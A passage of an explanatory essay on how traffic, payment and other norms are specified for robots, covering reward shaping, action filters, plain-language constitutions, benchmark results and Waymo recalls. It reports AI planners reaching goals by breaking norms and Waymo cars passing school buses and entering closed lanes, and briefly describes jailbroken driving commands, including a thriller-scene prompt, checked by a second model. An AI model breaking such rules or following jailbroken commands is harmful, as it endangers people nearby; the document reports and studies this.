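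Dagda and colleagues reported no such trade-off, largely because their second measure was how closely the policy matched the expert, which their training also rewarded. Their policy also had plenty of room to improve, since its average throttle error fell from 47% to 19% during the rule training, whereas Xiaomi's policy was already scoring around 90 on a benchmark that did not cover the new duty.

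The type of test also affects whether a trade-off appears. When the test is a set of separate images, stopping does not put the car behind later, but in Xiaomi's 15-second closed-loop drives, a car that waits or hesitates covers less ground. The lack of a trade-off in the Highway Code experiment therefore shows that the rules did not interfere with copying the expert. It does not show whether the car would have reached its destination as quickly.

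### Filtering actions while the robot runs

A *shield* is a run-time filter that confines a learning system to actions that keep it safe. Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. A shield can also operate during training, so the policy never has to break the rule to learn about it.

*Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) describes the *normative supervisor*, a filter designed for legal and social rules, with their exceptions and conflicts. In each state, the supervisor translates the robot's situation and the rules into defeasible deontic logic. A theorem prover then determines which available actions comply, and the policy selects from those.

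Suppose a taxi is approaching a red light, and its policy prefers accelerating to coasting and coasting to braking. The rule r1: red ⇒ O(¬cross) removes the first two options once they would carry the taxi over the line. If a police officer waves the taxi on, the stronger rule r2 defeats r1, and accelerating becomes available again. An engineer can later add a rule for signals that have lost power without retraining the policy.

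Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues tested the supervisor on variations of the computer game Pac-Man. The program can read every position in the game exactly, so the results provide evidence about the supervisor's reasoning but little about how well it would work with a dirty camera lens.

Neufeld also used the supervisor in training, where it penalises the policy for breaking the rules while a separate reward covers the task. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) acknowledges that this method has difficulty with duties that follow a breach. If every unlawful action receives the same penalty, the penalties don't teach the policy to choose the lesser breach. The paper suggests larger penalties for larger violations. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) extended the method to such cases by counting the violations.

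In the experiments in Neufeld's 2023 thesis, which again used simple games, the filter and the training were each effective but flawed, and they worked best together. For example, if a taxi's policy has never learned about red lights, the filter has to make it brake at every one, and the policy will keep choosing routes and speeds that make sense only if it can drive through. Training removes most of these clashes, and the filter catches violations that remain.

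### Restraining bolts

In science fiction, a *restraining bolt* is a device that keeps a robot obedient. The method with this name changes the robot's reward rather than filtering its actions. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) gave the robot and the authority that regulates it separate descriptions of the same world. A taxi's policy might receive only camera images, while the authority writes its requirements as a temporal logic formula using terms such as "red" and "cross". The policy earns extra reward for satisfying the formula, and learns to conform as far as it can while doing its task.

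Rewarding compliance can backfire, because a taxi that earned points for every stop at a red light might seek out red lights. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, used punishments instead. Each restraining bolt pairs a temporal formula describing a violation with a number of points to subtract. One bolt might subtract 50 points for crossing on red, and another might subtract 20 more for every five seconds the taxi then blocks the junction. The second applies only after the first violation, and it means the taxi loses fewer points if it clears the junction quickly. Their case studies covered exceptions, duties with time limits, and duties that follow a breach.

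Someone has to choose the points, and the taxi will still run the light if it loses fewer points for doing so than for waiting. According to Robohub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour*, the researchers set these numbers by trial and error and had to retrain the policy for every new rule. They also had no guarantee that the policy with the highest reward would break the fewest rules.

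In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) made each rule a separate objective. An algorithm sets the punishments, taking account of which rules have priority. The new version can also handle changes to the rules. Its formal guarantees on minimising violations apply to the best possible policy, and a trained network may fall short of that.

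### Constraints learned from shoppers

Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* (2025), built a filter from demonstrations in a simulated supermarket rather than from a statute. The simulator detects violations such as collisions, taking another shopper's trolley and leaving with food that nobody has paid for.

One learning system observes shoppers who follow the rules. If every shopper it has observed in a given position took the same action, it treats that action as obligatory there. If they took different actions, it treats all of those as permitted. It treats any other action as forbidden. It then learns the task by trial and error within these limits.

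The first task was to fetch a shopping basket. The learner might have to choose a move at 349 of the store's 437 positions. After 1,000 demonstrations, it had found a single obligatory action for 278 of those 349 (80%). It reached the basket nearly every time from the start of its own training, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner needed about 1,500 attempts to do well. An inverse reinforcement learning program took about 50 hours on the same task.

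The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because the demonstrator was a reinforcement learner that had already trained for 2,500 attempts, with a penalty for each violation. Using a human demonstrator would avoid this training. For a real robot, the more useful gain is that the constrained learner broke no rules as it learned. On the full shopping task, an ordinary learner could commit more than 50 violations in a single early attempt.

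Scheutz and Little also looked for more general duties by comparing two complete shopping trips. Their program found places both shoppers visited and recorded what changed between those places. It concluded that a shopper must get a basket, put food in it, pay and leave.

Only the duty to pay before leaving with the food resembles the law. The others are steps in shopping, and the program could not distinguish them from that duty because both shoppers took every step. Under these rules, a robot collecting a kettle already bought online would have to fill a basket and pay at the till. The researchers accept that an action their learner classifies as obligatory may only be the best one available.

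### When every action breaks a rule

Suppose the taxi has slid on ice and come to rest on a pedestrian crossing, with the signal red. Someone is walking past its front bumper and a van has stopped just behind it. Driving forward would break the duty to yield, reversing would hit the van, and staying put breaks the duty to keep the crossing clear. The methods respond differently:

| Method | Response |
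|---|---|
| Highway Code scores in the reward | favours the best average over the rules, weighed against copying the expert |
| Xiaomi's reward | favours the highest expected total of rewards and penalties |
| Shielding | assumes that a safe action always exists |
| Normative supervisor | offers a "lesser evil" |
| Restraining bolts | favours the smallest punishment, weighed against the task |
| Ordered restraining bolts | takes account of which rules have priority |
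| Constraints from demonstrations | treats any state that no demonstrator visited as forbidden |

Driving forward and staying put each break one rule, so an average with equal weights scores them the same. A ranking can separate them by putting the pedestrian's safety above the duty to keep the crossing clear. If a trained policy rarely encountered similar situations in training, its response may have little to do with the penalties its designers chose, a problem the table does not show.

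Scheutz and Little concede that their learner would not have learned how to get out of a state it had never seen. They suggest that it could fall back on its more general duties, or query a large pretrained model about whether the state really breaks a rule. In earlier work, Scheutz and a colleague gave each rule a weight and had the robot set aside the least important ones for as short a time as possible.

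An engineer can also write a fallback by hand for cases where the robot finds no lawful action. A delivery robot in a shop can usually stop and call an assistant, but a driverless taxi stranded on a crossing may have to choose which rule to break before anyone can answer.

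## Plain-language rules for robots run by general AI models

A robot's plans can also come from a *multimodal model*, a general AI model that takes in images and text and writes text. An engineer then specifies a duty by adding a sentence such as "Do not take anything out of a shop until someone has paid for it" to the *prompt*, the text the model receives with each request.

The formula for this duty needed predicates such as released(item) and a program to decide when each was true. With a plain-language rule, nobody has to define "paid" in advance, and the model interprets the word using the picture, the request and its training. Nobody has to record a robot shopping either, because developers have already trained the model on a vast amount of text and pictures, many of which involve shops.

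### From a request to a plan

Suppose a customer tells her robot, "bring me a drink from the shop". The robot could handle this with the kind of prompt used by Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *NormAct*, which tested models on everyday tasks in a simulator. The prompt lists the actions the robot can perform, such as moving to an object, picking it up or speaking to someone. It adds the camera image, a copy of the image in which every object has a number, and the request. The model replies with a list of actions, which other software turns into movements. Two possible replies are:

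| Step | Without payment | With payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | go to the fridge | go to the fridge |
| 2 | take can 31 | take can 31 |
| 3 | go to the customer | go to the till |
| 4 | hand over the can | ask the assistant to charge the customer's account |
| 5 | | wait until the shop's system releases the can |
| 6 | | go to the customer and hand over the can |

Both plans get the customer her drink, and her request doesn't mention payment. The model writes its plan one piece at a time, and each piece depends on all the text before it. A rule about paying is part of that text, so it makes the second plan more likely. The model can still produce the first plan, which a shield would rule out.

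Whether a robot can follow a rule also depends on the actions available to it. Zhao and colleagues gave their models 18 actions, none of which was paying. To pay, a robot with that list would have to ask an assistant for help or operate the till as it would a light switch. If the shop had only card machines that the robot couldn't use, it might have no lawful way to bring the drink, even if the model interpreted the rule correctly.

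### AutoRT's constitution

*AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind at Google DeepMind. The company used it to collect training data from robots in four office buildings, recording 77,000 attempts at tasks over seven months. One model described the images from a robot's camera. A language model then proposed tasks, such as wiping a table, and was prompted a second time to reject any that were unsuitable.

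Both prompts contained a *robot constitution*, a list of rules in ordinary English. The first three came from Isaac Asimov's science fiction and were ranked in this order: a robot may not injure a human, must protect itself and must obey orders. Ahn and colleagues moved self-protection above obedience, reversing Asimov's order, because they thought their robots needed more protection from people's requests. Further rules kept the robots away from living things, sharp objects and electrical equipment, and described physical limits such as having only one arm.

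To test the constitution, the team set up five scenes containing objects the robot should leave alone, including knives and lifelike toy animals. Without the rules, 9 of 50 proposed tasks (18%) were safe and feasible. With the rules in the first prompt, 35 of 50 (70%) were. With the rules in both prompts, 30 tasks passed, of which 25 (83%) were safe and feasible.

In ordinary scenes, the second prompt caught 17 of 31 unsuitable tasks. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not follow the rules in its prompt, and they also used safeguards outside the constitution. The robots stopped if the force on a joint was too high, and a person had to keep them in sight unless their workspace was fenced off.

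The prompts also described the robot as "ethical and law abiding", but none of the rules covers traffic, property or payment. On a shopping trip, the rules would stop the robot from collecting a kettle, because a kettle is electrical, but would let it take a can of lemonade without paying. If the customer ordered it to take the can, the rule on obeying orders would require it to do so. Only the words "law abiding" would discourage this, and the model would have to work out what the law is.

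### Rules generated from photographs

Writing a constitution by hand has the same weakness as writing formulas, because somebody has to think of the cases. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used models to generate the cases instead. They started with ordinary photographs of homes and offices. A multimodal model suggested a change that would make each scene risky, such as putting a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator made the change.

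The model then generated several jobs for the robot in that scene, with good, neutral and bad instructions for each. Picking up the chainsaw might suit a demolition robot but not a robot butler clearing the table. The model also generated rules to prevent the bad outcomes, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being.

This produced thousands of overlapping rules. A merging program added a rule to the constitution only if the constitution didn't already cover it and the rule caused no ethical conflict. An amending program then repeatedly prompted a model to describe a situation in which a rule would give the wrong result and to rewrite the rule to deal with it. For example, a ban on injuring humans would stop a robot surgeon from operating, so the amended version allows harm that is necessary to prevent greater harm.

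The team built the ASIMOV benchmark to score the constitutions, using the altered photographs, American hospital records of injuries, and invented dilemmas. Each question describes a situation and an instruction, and the model has to classify the instruction as violating its constitution or not. The answer counts as correct if it matches people's judgement of whether the instruction is undesirable.

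The team scored each constitution in two ways. In the second, they told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still to follow its constitution strictly. This tests how well the rules work when the model's own judgement is unreliable. All the figures below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Rules | Normal | Good and bad reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
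| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| The same 32, amended five times | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The constitution behind the paper's headline 84.3% average scored only about four points more in normal use than no constitution. The comparison is imperfect, because the model without rules was asked instead whether the instruction was undesirable. A constitution consisting only of "Do no harm" scored 86.3% in normal use. Most of the performance therefore came from the model's own judgement, and the detailed rules mattered mainly when the prompt had inverted that judgement.

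The best constitution is also about 298,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit the rules before using them, but few lawyers could check a text that long for contradictions. A set of 32 rules derived from science fiction and amended twice did nearly as well, averaging 82.3%, and is only about 12,500 characters long.

Most of the generated rules are advice on safety and good work, such as cleaning up spills promptly. A few come close to legal duties, such as the instructions in the 64-rule constitution to "respect the privacy and property of others" and not to access confidential information without authorisation. Neither that list nor the 32-rule one includes traffic signals or payment, presumably because the photographs showed homes and offices.

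Street photographs might produce some traffic rules, but the method uses a model to look for undesirable outcomes, and a legal duty can apply even when nothing bad would happen. For example, a robot crossing an empty street on red may look harmless. The benchmark has the same limitation because it counts the answers people approve of as correct, and people might well approve of that crossing.

Some generated rules are too broad to use as written. In a live demonstration, a model flagged cutting a banana as a violation because its constitution protected fragile items. Another rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which would make it hard for the robot to enter a shop.

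### Reaching the goal without following the norm

A constitution helps only if the model applies it to the scene in front of the robot. Zhao and colleagues tested whether models would do the right thing when nobody stated the rule. They built 550 simulated scenes, 50 for each of 11 ordinary tasks that the robot could complete properly or improperly. In one task, the robot had to get to a bin across the road, with a crosswalk in view. In another, it had to collect a toy from a pickup point where people were queuing.

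The tests covered GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose developers have all since released newer models. Each model attempted every scene in three ways: with no hint, with a broad hint such as "Please follow traffic rules", and with a specific hint such as a reminder to use the crosswalk.

Without a hint, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, they reached the goal by breaking the norm. Hints helped considerably:

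| Hint | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| Broad | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| Specific | 63.8% | 50.6% |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. These four are the closest to legal duties, and the figures show how often the models followed the norm:

| Task | No hint | Broad hint | Specific hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the crosswalk | 37.3% | 42.7% | 38.7% |
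| Wait in the queue | 9.3% | 35.3% | 32.0% |
| Stay out of a private bedroom | 0.7% | 16.7% | 71.3% |
| Leave a friend's belongings alone | 56.0% | 93.3% | 100% |

The specific hint about the crosswalk added only two successes in 150 trials. The models can presumably identify what a crosswalk is for, so they probably had trouble turning the reminder into a route. In this simulator, a model travels mainly by naming an object to move to. If it names only the bin, other software chooses the route. To cross lawfully, it has to name the crosswalk first.

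The perfect score for belongings means only that the models never took anything when given the specific hint. In these scenes the robot is thirsty at a friend's house, and it reaches the goal by asking the friend for a drink. With the hint, the models did this in only 59.3% of trials. In the rest, they followed the norm without completing the task. The scoring is also stricter than the hint, because it counts taking a drink as a violation even if the friend has just agreed to it, while the hint forbids touching things only "without permission".

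Zhao and colleagues used another model to classify the failures. Failures to recognise the norm fell from 47.3% of trials without a hint to 12.5% with a specific one, but failures to reconcile the norm with the goal rose from 6.8% to 21.9%. The classification is approximate, because a human reviewer agreed with it in 97 of 120 cases.

The 24.7% is a poor estimate of how a commercial robot would behave, because the basic prompt contained no standing rules about law or manners and a company would presumably include some. The figure does show that a capable model given only a task can't be relied on to supply the rules itself.

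### Retrieved norms and scene descriptions

One way to supply rules is to search a large collection for those that fit the situation. Zhao and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro. Their program searched more than 150,000 norms using the task, the visible objects and the location, and added the five best matches to the prompt. They compared this with a written description of the relevant parts of the scene. For the pickup point, the description mentioned that several people were standing in line. They also trained a small model to write a hint from the camera image.

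| Added to the prompt | Reached the goal | Followed the norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.6% | 21.6% | 19.5% |
| Five retrieved norms | 83.6% | 24.5% | 23.1% |
| Hint from the small model | 74.2% | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| Description of the scene | 67.5% | 67.1% | 50.2% |
| Specific rule | 74.9% | 70.4% | 59.6% |

The retrieved norms barely helped, but the description worked almost as well as the rule. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model's main difficulty is identifying which visible facts matter, since it can usually infer the norm once someone points them out.

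That is plausible, but the comparison is biased towards the descriptions. Nobody checked whether the five retrieved norms were relevant, so a poor search could have produced the same result. The people who wrote the descriptions knew which norm each scene was testing, and choosing to mention a relevant detail, such as the queue, already reveals much of the answer. The bedroom task's description even included an instruction to consider whether the robot should go in.

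The small model's hints are better evidence, because it had to pick out the important facts without being given the norm. It identified the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, but in only 34% of the queue scenes. However, its training images covered the same 11 tasks, so it might do much worse on a new task.

This suggests that, for the drink, pasting the law of sale into the prompt would achieve little by itself. A short statement that the shop's system has not released can 31 would probably do more, because it gives the model the fact that triggers the payment rule. The shop's system would have to provide that fact.

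### "Just take it"

Suppose the customer sees a long queue at the till and tells the robot, "Just take it." This instruction conflicts with the rule.

In 2015 Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz described a symbolic method for deciding when a robot should refuse an instruction. Before acting, the robot checks whether it knows how to carry out the instruction, is able to, and can do so now, whether the speaker's role obliges it to obey, and whether the action would break a norm. If a check fails, the robot can give the reason. In their demonstration, a small humanoid robot refused to walk off the edge of a table because nothing would support it, then agreed after the person promised to catch it.

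The method makes refusal predictable, but someone has to write the norms and the facts they depend on. The demonstration also shows a risk, because the robot changed its decision because of a promise. A customer in the shop might similarly say, "I've already paid." The robot should check that with the shop, because the customer may be mistaken or lying.

Developers train general models to refuse many harmful requests, but people can often get around this with misleading prompts. Sermanet and colleagues examined seven driving commands that earlier researchers had obtained this way, including ones to ignore a stop sign and a traffic light. They assumed that the model driving the car had already been fooled, and had a separate copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro check each command.

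With no constitution, the checker caught five of the seven unacceptable commands. It caught all seven when it was prompted to list good and bad actions first and reminded that the situation was real. Given one constitution of 24 amended rules, it caught all seven with or without these additions. Given a rule to do what a good person would do, it caught only five, even with the additions. The test was very small and contained no acceptable commands, so a checker that rejected every command would also have scored 100%.

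One of the misleading prompts asked for a scene from a thriller in which a driver speeds up at an intersection. The checker with the 24 rules flagged this as dangerous and suggested that the driver make sure the intersection is clear before speeding through. This may reduce the danger, but it would still be illegal at a red light. A checker that uses a constitution made of safety rules can therefore reject an unlawful order as dangerous but allow a safer version of the same offence.

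None of the three projects reports how often a model refuses an order to take unpaid goods. The scenes with a friend's belongings come closest, but nobody in them orders the robot to break the norm. Asimov's laws would be a bad guide here because they allow a robot to disobey only to protect people. A shopping robot's constitution needs to put the duty to pay above the customer's orders and state that the customer's word is not proof of payment.

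### Wide coverage without proof

The payment formula had to be revised to cover restaurant bills, refunds, credit and free samples. A general model may handle many such cases from a one-sentence rule, because it contains some information about how restaurants and shops work. A lawyer can read that rule, and an engineer can change it in a minute. For duties with vague terms, such as not interfering unreasonably with pedestrians, a rule typed in plain language may be the only practical starting point.

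But it is hard to predict how a change of wording will affect behaviour. Amending Asimov's laws once, with the aim of improving them, lowered their average score from 75.1% to 69.7%. In the queue scenes, telling the models not to cut in line worked slightly less well than a general reminder. An engineer therefore has to repeat the tests whenever the text changes or the developer updates the model.

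Like random tests of a learned rule, these trials cannot rule out failure, even with a perfect result. With the specific hint, the models left the friend's belongings alone in all 150 trials, but a robot that broke the rule on 2% of visits would have about a 5% chance of passing 150 independent trials. The real trials were all variations on one situation, so they are weaker evidence than independent trials would be.

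To make a robot pay in a shop, an engineer can combine the typed rule with a filter that stops the robot from leaving until the shop's system has released every item. The rule makes the model more likely to go to the till instead of repeatedly trying to leave. If someone persuades the model to take an item without paying, the filter still stops the robot at the door.

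## How specifications carry over to new situations and places

Engineers specify a duty with certain situations in mind, but the robot then encounters situations they didn't plan for. A filter at a shop door, for example, works only if it can query the shop's records. The next shop may have no such system, the power may fail, or the customer may take her robot abroad.

### Five kinds of change

The smallest change is a *new scene under the same rule*, such as a junction the taxi has never visited. The formula G(cross → ¬red) still applies unedited, but the program has to work out which signal governs which line. A trained policy copes if it learned to use the signal rather than a cue that usually appeared with it. The planner Smirnova and colleagues fine-tuned passed most of its test scenes on maps it had not trained on, so this kind of transfer can work, at least when the planner receives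 the signs as data. A plain-language rule covers any junction that fits its wording, but the model still has to connect the wording to the scene. The models Zhao and colleagues tested often failed to use a crosswalk even after a reminder.

In a *rare condition*, the duty stays the same but the facts or the robot's abilities are unusual. A taxi at 50 km/h that reacts in one second and brakes at 3 m/s² needs about 46 m to stop. If ice cuts its braking to 1 m/s², it needs 13.9 + 13.9²/2 = 110.5 m. If its program still assumes 3 m/s², the taxi will slide over the line even though the formula is right. With three seconds of amber, the taxi can always either stop or reach the line before red if it approaches at up to 12 m/s in normal conditions, but only up to 4 m/s (about 14 km/h) on ice.

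A trained policy has few recordings of driving on ice to learn from, and in the Highway Code experiment the expert it copied often drove too fast on ice. A general model can output "ice is slippery", but that doesn't give the planner a distance in metres.

A car may also detect a condition and still not respond to it safely. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that Waymo removed roads with a high flood risk from its service area while it worked on a fix. This is a sensible stopgap, but it depends on predicting which roads will flood.

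An *unlisted exception* is a good reason to depart from a rule that the written rule doesn't mention, such as a signal stuck on red. A robot with the formula waits indefinitely. A trained policy does whatever it learned to do in the most similar scenes, which could be waiting or creeping forward. A general model may treat a broken light as different, because its training text probably mentions broken lights. The same flexibility could lead it to accept a hurried passenger's false claim that a working light is broken.

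The formula also makes the robot's behaviour easier to explain afterwards. Scheutz and Little argue that an agent with explicit norms can cite them to justify what it did, even when two of them conflicted. A policy that has only learned norms through training represents which action to take but does not record that there was a conflict.

*Another jurisdiction or an amended law* changes the duty without changing the scene. California requires a driver to stop at a signal that has lost power. The British Highway Code advises drivers to treat such a junction as unmarked and proceed with great care, so there is no general duty to stop. An engineer can change the formula or the written instruction in minutes and then repeat the tests. A policy trained in California will keep stopping at unpowered British signals until somebody retrains it or gives it another input, and the camera image will not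 reveal the mistake.

The last change is *a duty never specified*. A delivery robot built for sidewalks may have a complete set of traffic rules but none about payment when its operator first sends it into a shop. Its formulas don't cover taking the kettle without paying, so the outcome depends on the default. If the robot may do anything that no rule forbids, it can take the kettle. A policy trained on street recordings has no examples of paying at a till. A general model may recognise the duty, but the models Zhao and colleagues tested usually failed to follow norms that nobody mentioned.

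| Change | Formula | Trained policy | Plain-language rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scene, same rule | holds if the robot identifies the signal and the line | holds if training separated the signal from other cues | holds if the model connects the words with the scene |
| Rare condition | the rule holds, but its constants may be wrong | weak, because recordings are scarce | general knowledge helps, but gives no reliable numbers |
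| Unlisted exception | obeys the rule to the letter | hard to predict | may find the exception or invent one |
| Other jurisdiction or amended law | needs an edit and new tests | keeps the old behaviour until retrained | needs an edit and new tests |
| Duty never specified | gives no verdict, so the default decides | has no reason to comply | may recognise the duty, but unreliably |

Nobody seems to have tested one robot under all five changes with all three kinds of specification. The first row draws on the most measurements. The entries on unlisted exceptions are mainly inferences from how the methods work.

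### Rules, words and purposes

Legal philosophers debated how rules apply to unforeseen cases long before anyone had to program robots to handle them. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases. A judge can simply apply the rule to cases in the core, but has to decide cases in the penumbra on some other ground because the words don't settle them. Hart later added that legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and so have not yet decided what they would want in the cases they missed.

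Lon Fuller replied the same year in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, but it is far from obvious that the rule should exclude it, and to decide we have to ask what the rule is for.

Fuller's other example is a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man nods off sitting upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but has not fallen asleep. Read literally, the rule applies to the passenger but not to the man with the pillow, although its purpose suggests the opposite.

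Hart's penumbra is a familiar engineering problem, since somebody has to decide whether vehicle(x) is true of a toy car. People can settle many such questions beforehand, as Bhuiyan and colleagues did for "safely overtake". Fuller's cases are harder because a program can correctly determine that asleep is true of the passenger and still reach the wrong verdict. Better sensors or sharper definitions would not prevent that error.

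A signal stuck on red is a case like Fuller's. The light is red by any definition, so G(cross → ¬red) forbids crossing, even though the signal no longer serves its purpose of letting streams of traffic take turns.

However, it is dangerous for a robot to consider only a rule's purpose. A robot that reasoned only from the aim of preventing collisions would run a working red light on an empty street at night, because crossing would hurt nobody there too. Signals also let a driver with a green light go without wondering whether someone on the side road has judged the junction clear. That benefit depends on people treating a red light as a fixed rule, which is a practical argument for Hart's settled core.

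Sensors in the road can fail to detect small vehicles and leave them stuck at a red light, so some legislatures have written an exception for them. Virginia lets a motorcyclist, moped rider or cyclist proceed after stopping for two full signal cycles or two minutes, whichever is shorter, if it is safe and they yield to others. The exception does not list driverless taxis, though one can argue from its purpose that it should. But the legislature chose which vehicles to include, so a manufacturer would be taking a risk by extending the exception on its own.

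The robot must also establish that the signal is stuck. Suppose the signal is stuck at one arrival in 10,000, and a working signal stays red for more than three minutes at one arrival in 1,000. After three minutes, the odds that the signal is stuck are about 1 to 10. If a working signal stays red for more than ten minutes at one arrival in a million, the odds rise to 100 to 1 after ten minutes.

Even then, the cross traffic may have a green light and expect nobody to pull out. The robot should therefore report the fault, look for a lawful way round and contact its operator. The operator can ask for a police officer to direct traffic. Once the officer waves the robot through, a rule that the engineer has written covers the case.

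### Can data teach the spirit of a norm?

In *Understanding the spirit of a norm* (2023), Arnold and Scheutz use the stuck signal as an example of a limit that competent people understand without being told. They argue that training on data alone will not teach a robot such limits. A reinforcement learner receives examples of behaviour paired with praise or blame, but these may not show why people enforced the norm in one case and not in another. Their example is an unattended plate of cookies with a sign that reads "Take One". Someone could take the plate with all the remaining cookies and still claim not to have broken the rule.

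If every recorded signal works, "wait for green" and "wait for your turn" fit the data equally well. This is the same problem as the red light that always came with a stopped car. Recordings of drivers who gave up on a stuck signal would distinguish the two rules, but the policy might then learn "go after three minutes", which fails at a railway crossing when a long freight train is coming.

Arnold and Scheutz don't think longer written rules solve the problem either, because added qualifications can still leave out what matters. They recommend combining common-sense inference with learning from data. They describe a case from Pittsburgh in which a delivery robot obeyed the traffic signal but endangered a wheelchair user, because it waited in the middle of a curb cut (the ramp from the sidewalk to the road) and blocked the user's way off the crosswalk.

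They also mention a shop fire, which might justify leaving without paying for an item. The payment formula only forbids leaving *with* the kettle, though, so the robot can put it down and go. Some exceptions that seem necessary are not needed if the specification restricts the right act.

Arnold and Scheutz's argument is strongest against systems that learn only from a reward signal. A model that learns from court judgments and driving manuals, by contrast, has been trained on explanations of what many rules are for. Experiments are needed to show whether it applies these explanations at the right moment, but they offer scenarios instead. The low scores without hints in Zhao and colleagues' tests support Arnold and Scheutz's argument.

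### Waymo and stopped school buses

Most of the public record of how specifications work on real streets comes from driverless cars. Regulators' documents describe what the cars did and sometimes include the company's explanation. They rarely show whether engineers wrote a duty as a rule, trained the car on examples or did both, so we can't use them to determine which method is better.

American school buses show flashing red lights and extend a stop arm while pupils get on and off, and other drivers generally have to stop and wait. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report about a Waymo car. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) describes how the car came out of a side street, passed in front of a stopped school bus near pupils getting off, and turned left around the bus.

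That December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and explained part of the problem in its filing. The company had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, its software sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

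The bus rule had not changed, and the feature for keeping out of the way predated the fault. A change to another part of the software brought the two into conflict. An engineer therefore has to repeat the tests of a legal duty after any update, even one unrelated to that duty.

Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 and reported no collisions. By 17 November it had updated every affected car so that staying stopped for a school bus took priority over keeping out of the way. But BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed 19 violations, at least five of them after the update that Waymo had described as the fix. The Straits Times reports six more in Atlanta.

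NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry into whether the remedy worked covers 2,895 cars and remains open. One of its aims, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, is to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports". At least one later breach followed a remote assistant's wrong answer, so the breaches may have more than one cause. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had met, but the figure does not seem to be public, so the public cannot work out a failure rate.

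### Closed lanes and hidden officers

On freeways, the duty was to keep out of closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times in April 2026. Waymo restricted its freeway driving and made some operational changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

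According to the filing, the cars either failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The remedy for the 3,871 recalled vehicles therefore addressed both detection and priorities, and also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

The remedy did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November three cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another car tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a video in which the car turned on its indicator.

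California then banned Waymo's robotaxis from freeways on 11 November. To have the ban lifted, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. After the ban, Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other cities.

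Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo is still working on the permanent remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports 11 entries into closed lanes since the start of October. Three happened on 9 November, three days after Waymo tightened the cars' operating limits. A temporary measure now covers all 4,488 affected cars. In late November, Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* reported that nobody knew when driverless freeway trips would resume.

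The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. In May, a Waymo car recognised an officer's signal to stop and waited at the line. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. When the junction looked clear, the car set off without permission and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that the system had not fully maintained the officer's command while the officer was out of sight. The company completed an update on 6 November.

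Temporal logic can express the difference, whatever form Waymo's own software takes. Compare two versions of the duty:

G(officer_stops → ¬cross)

G(officer_stops → (¬cross W officer_releases))

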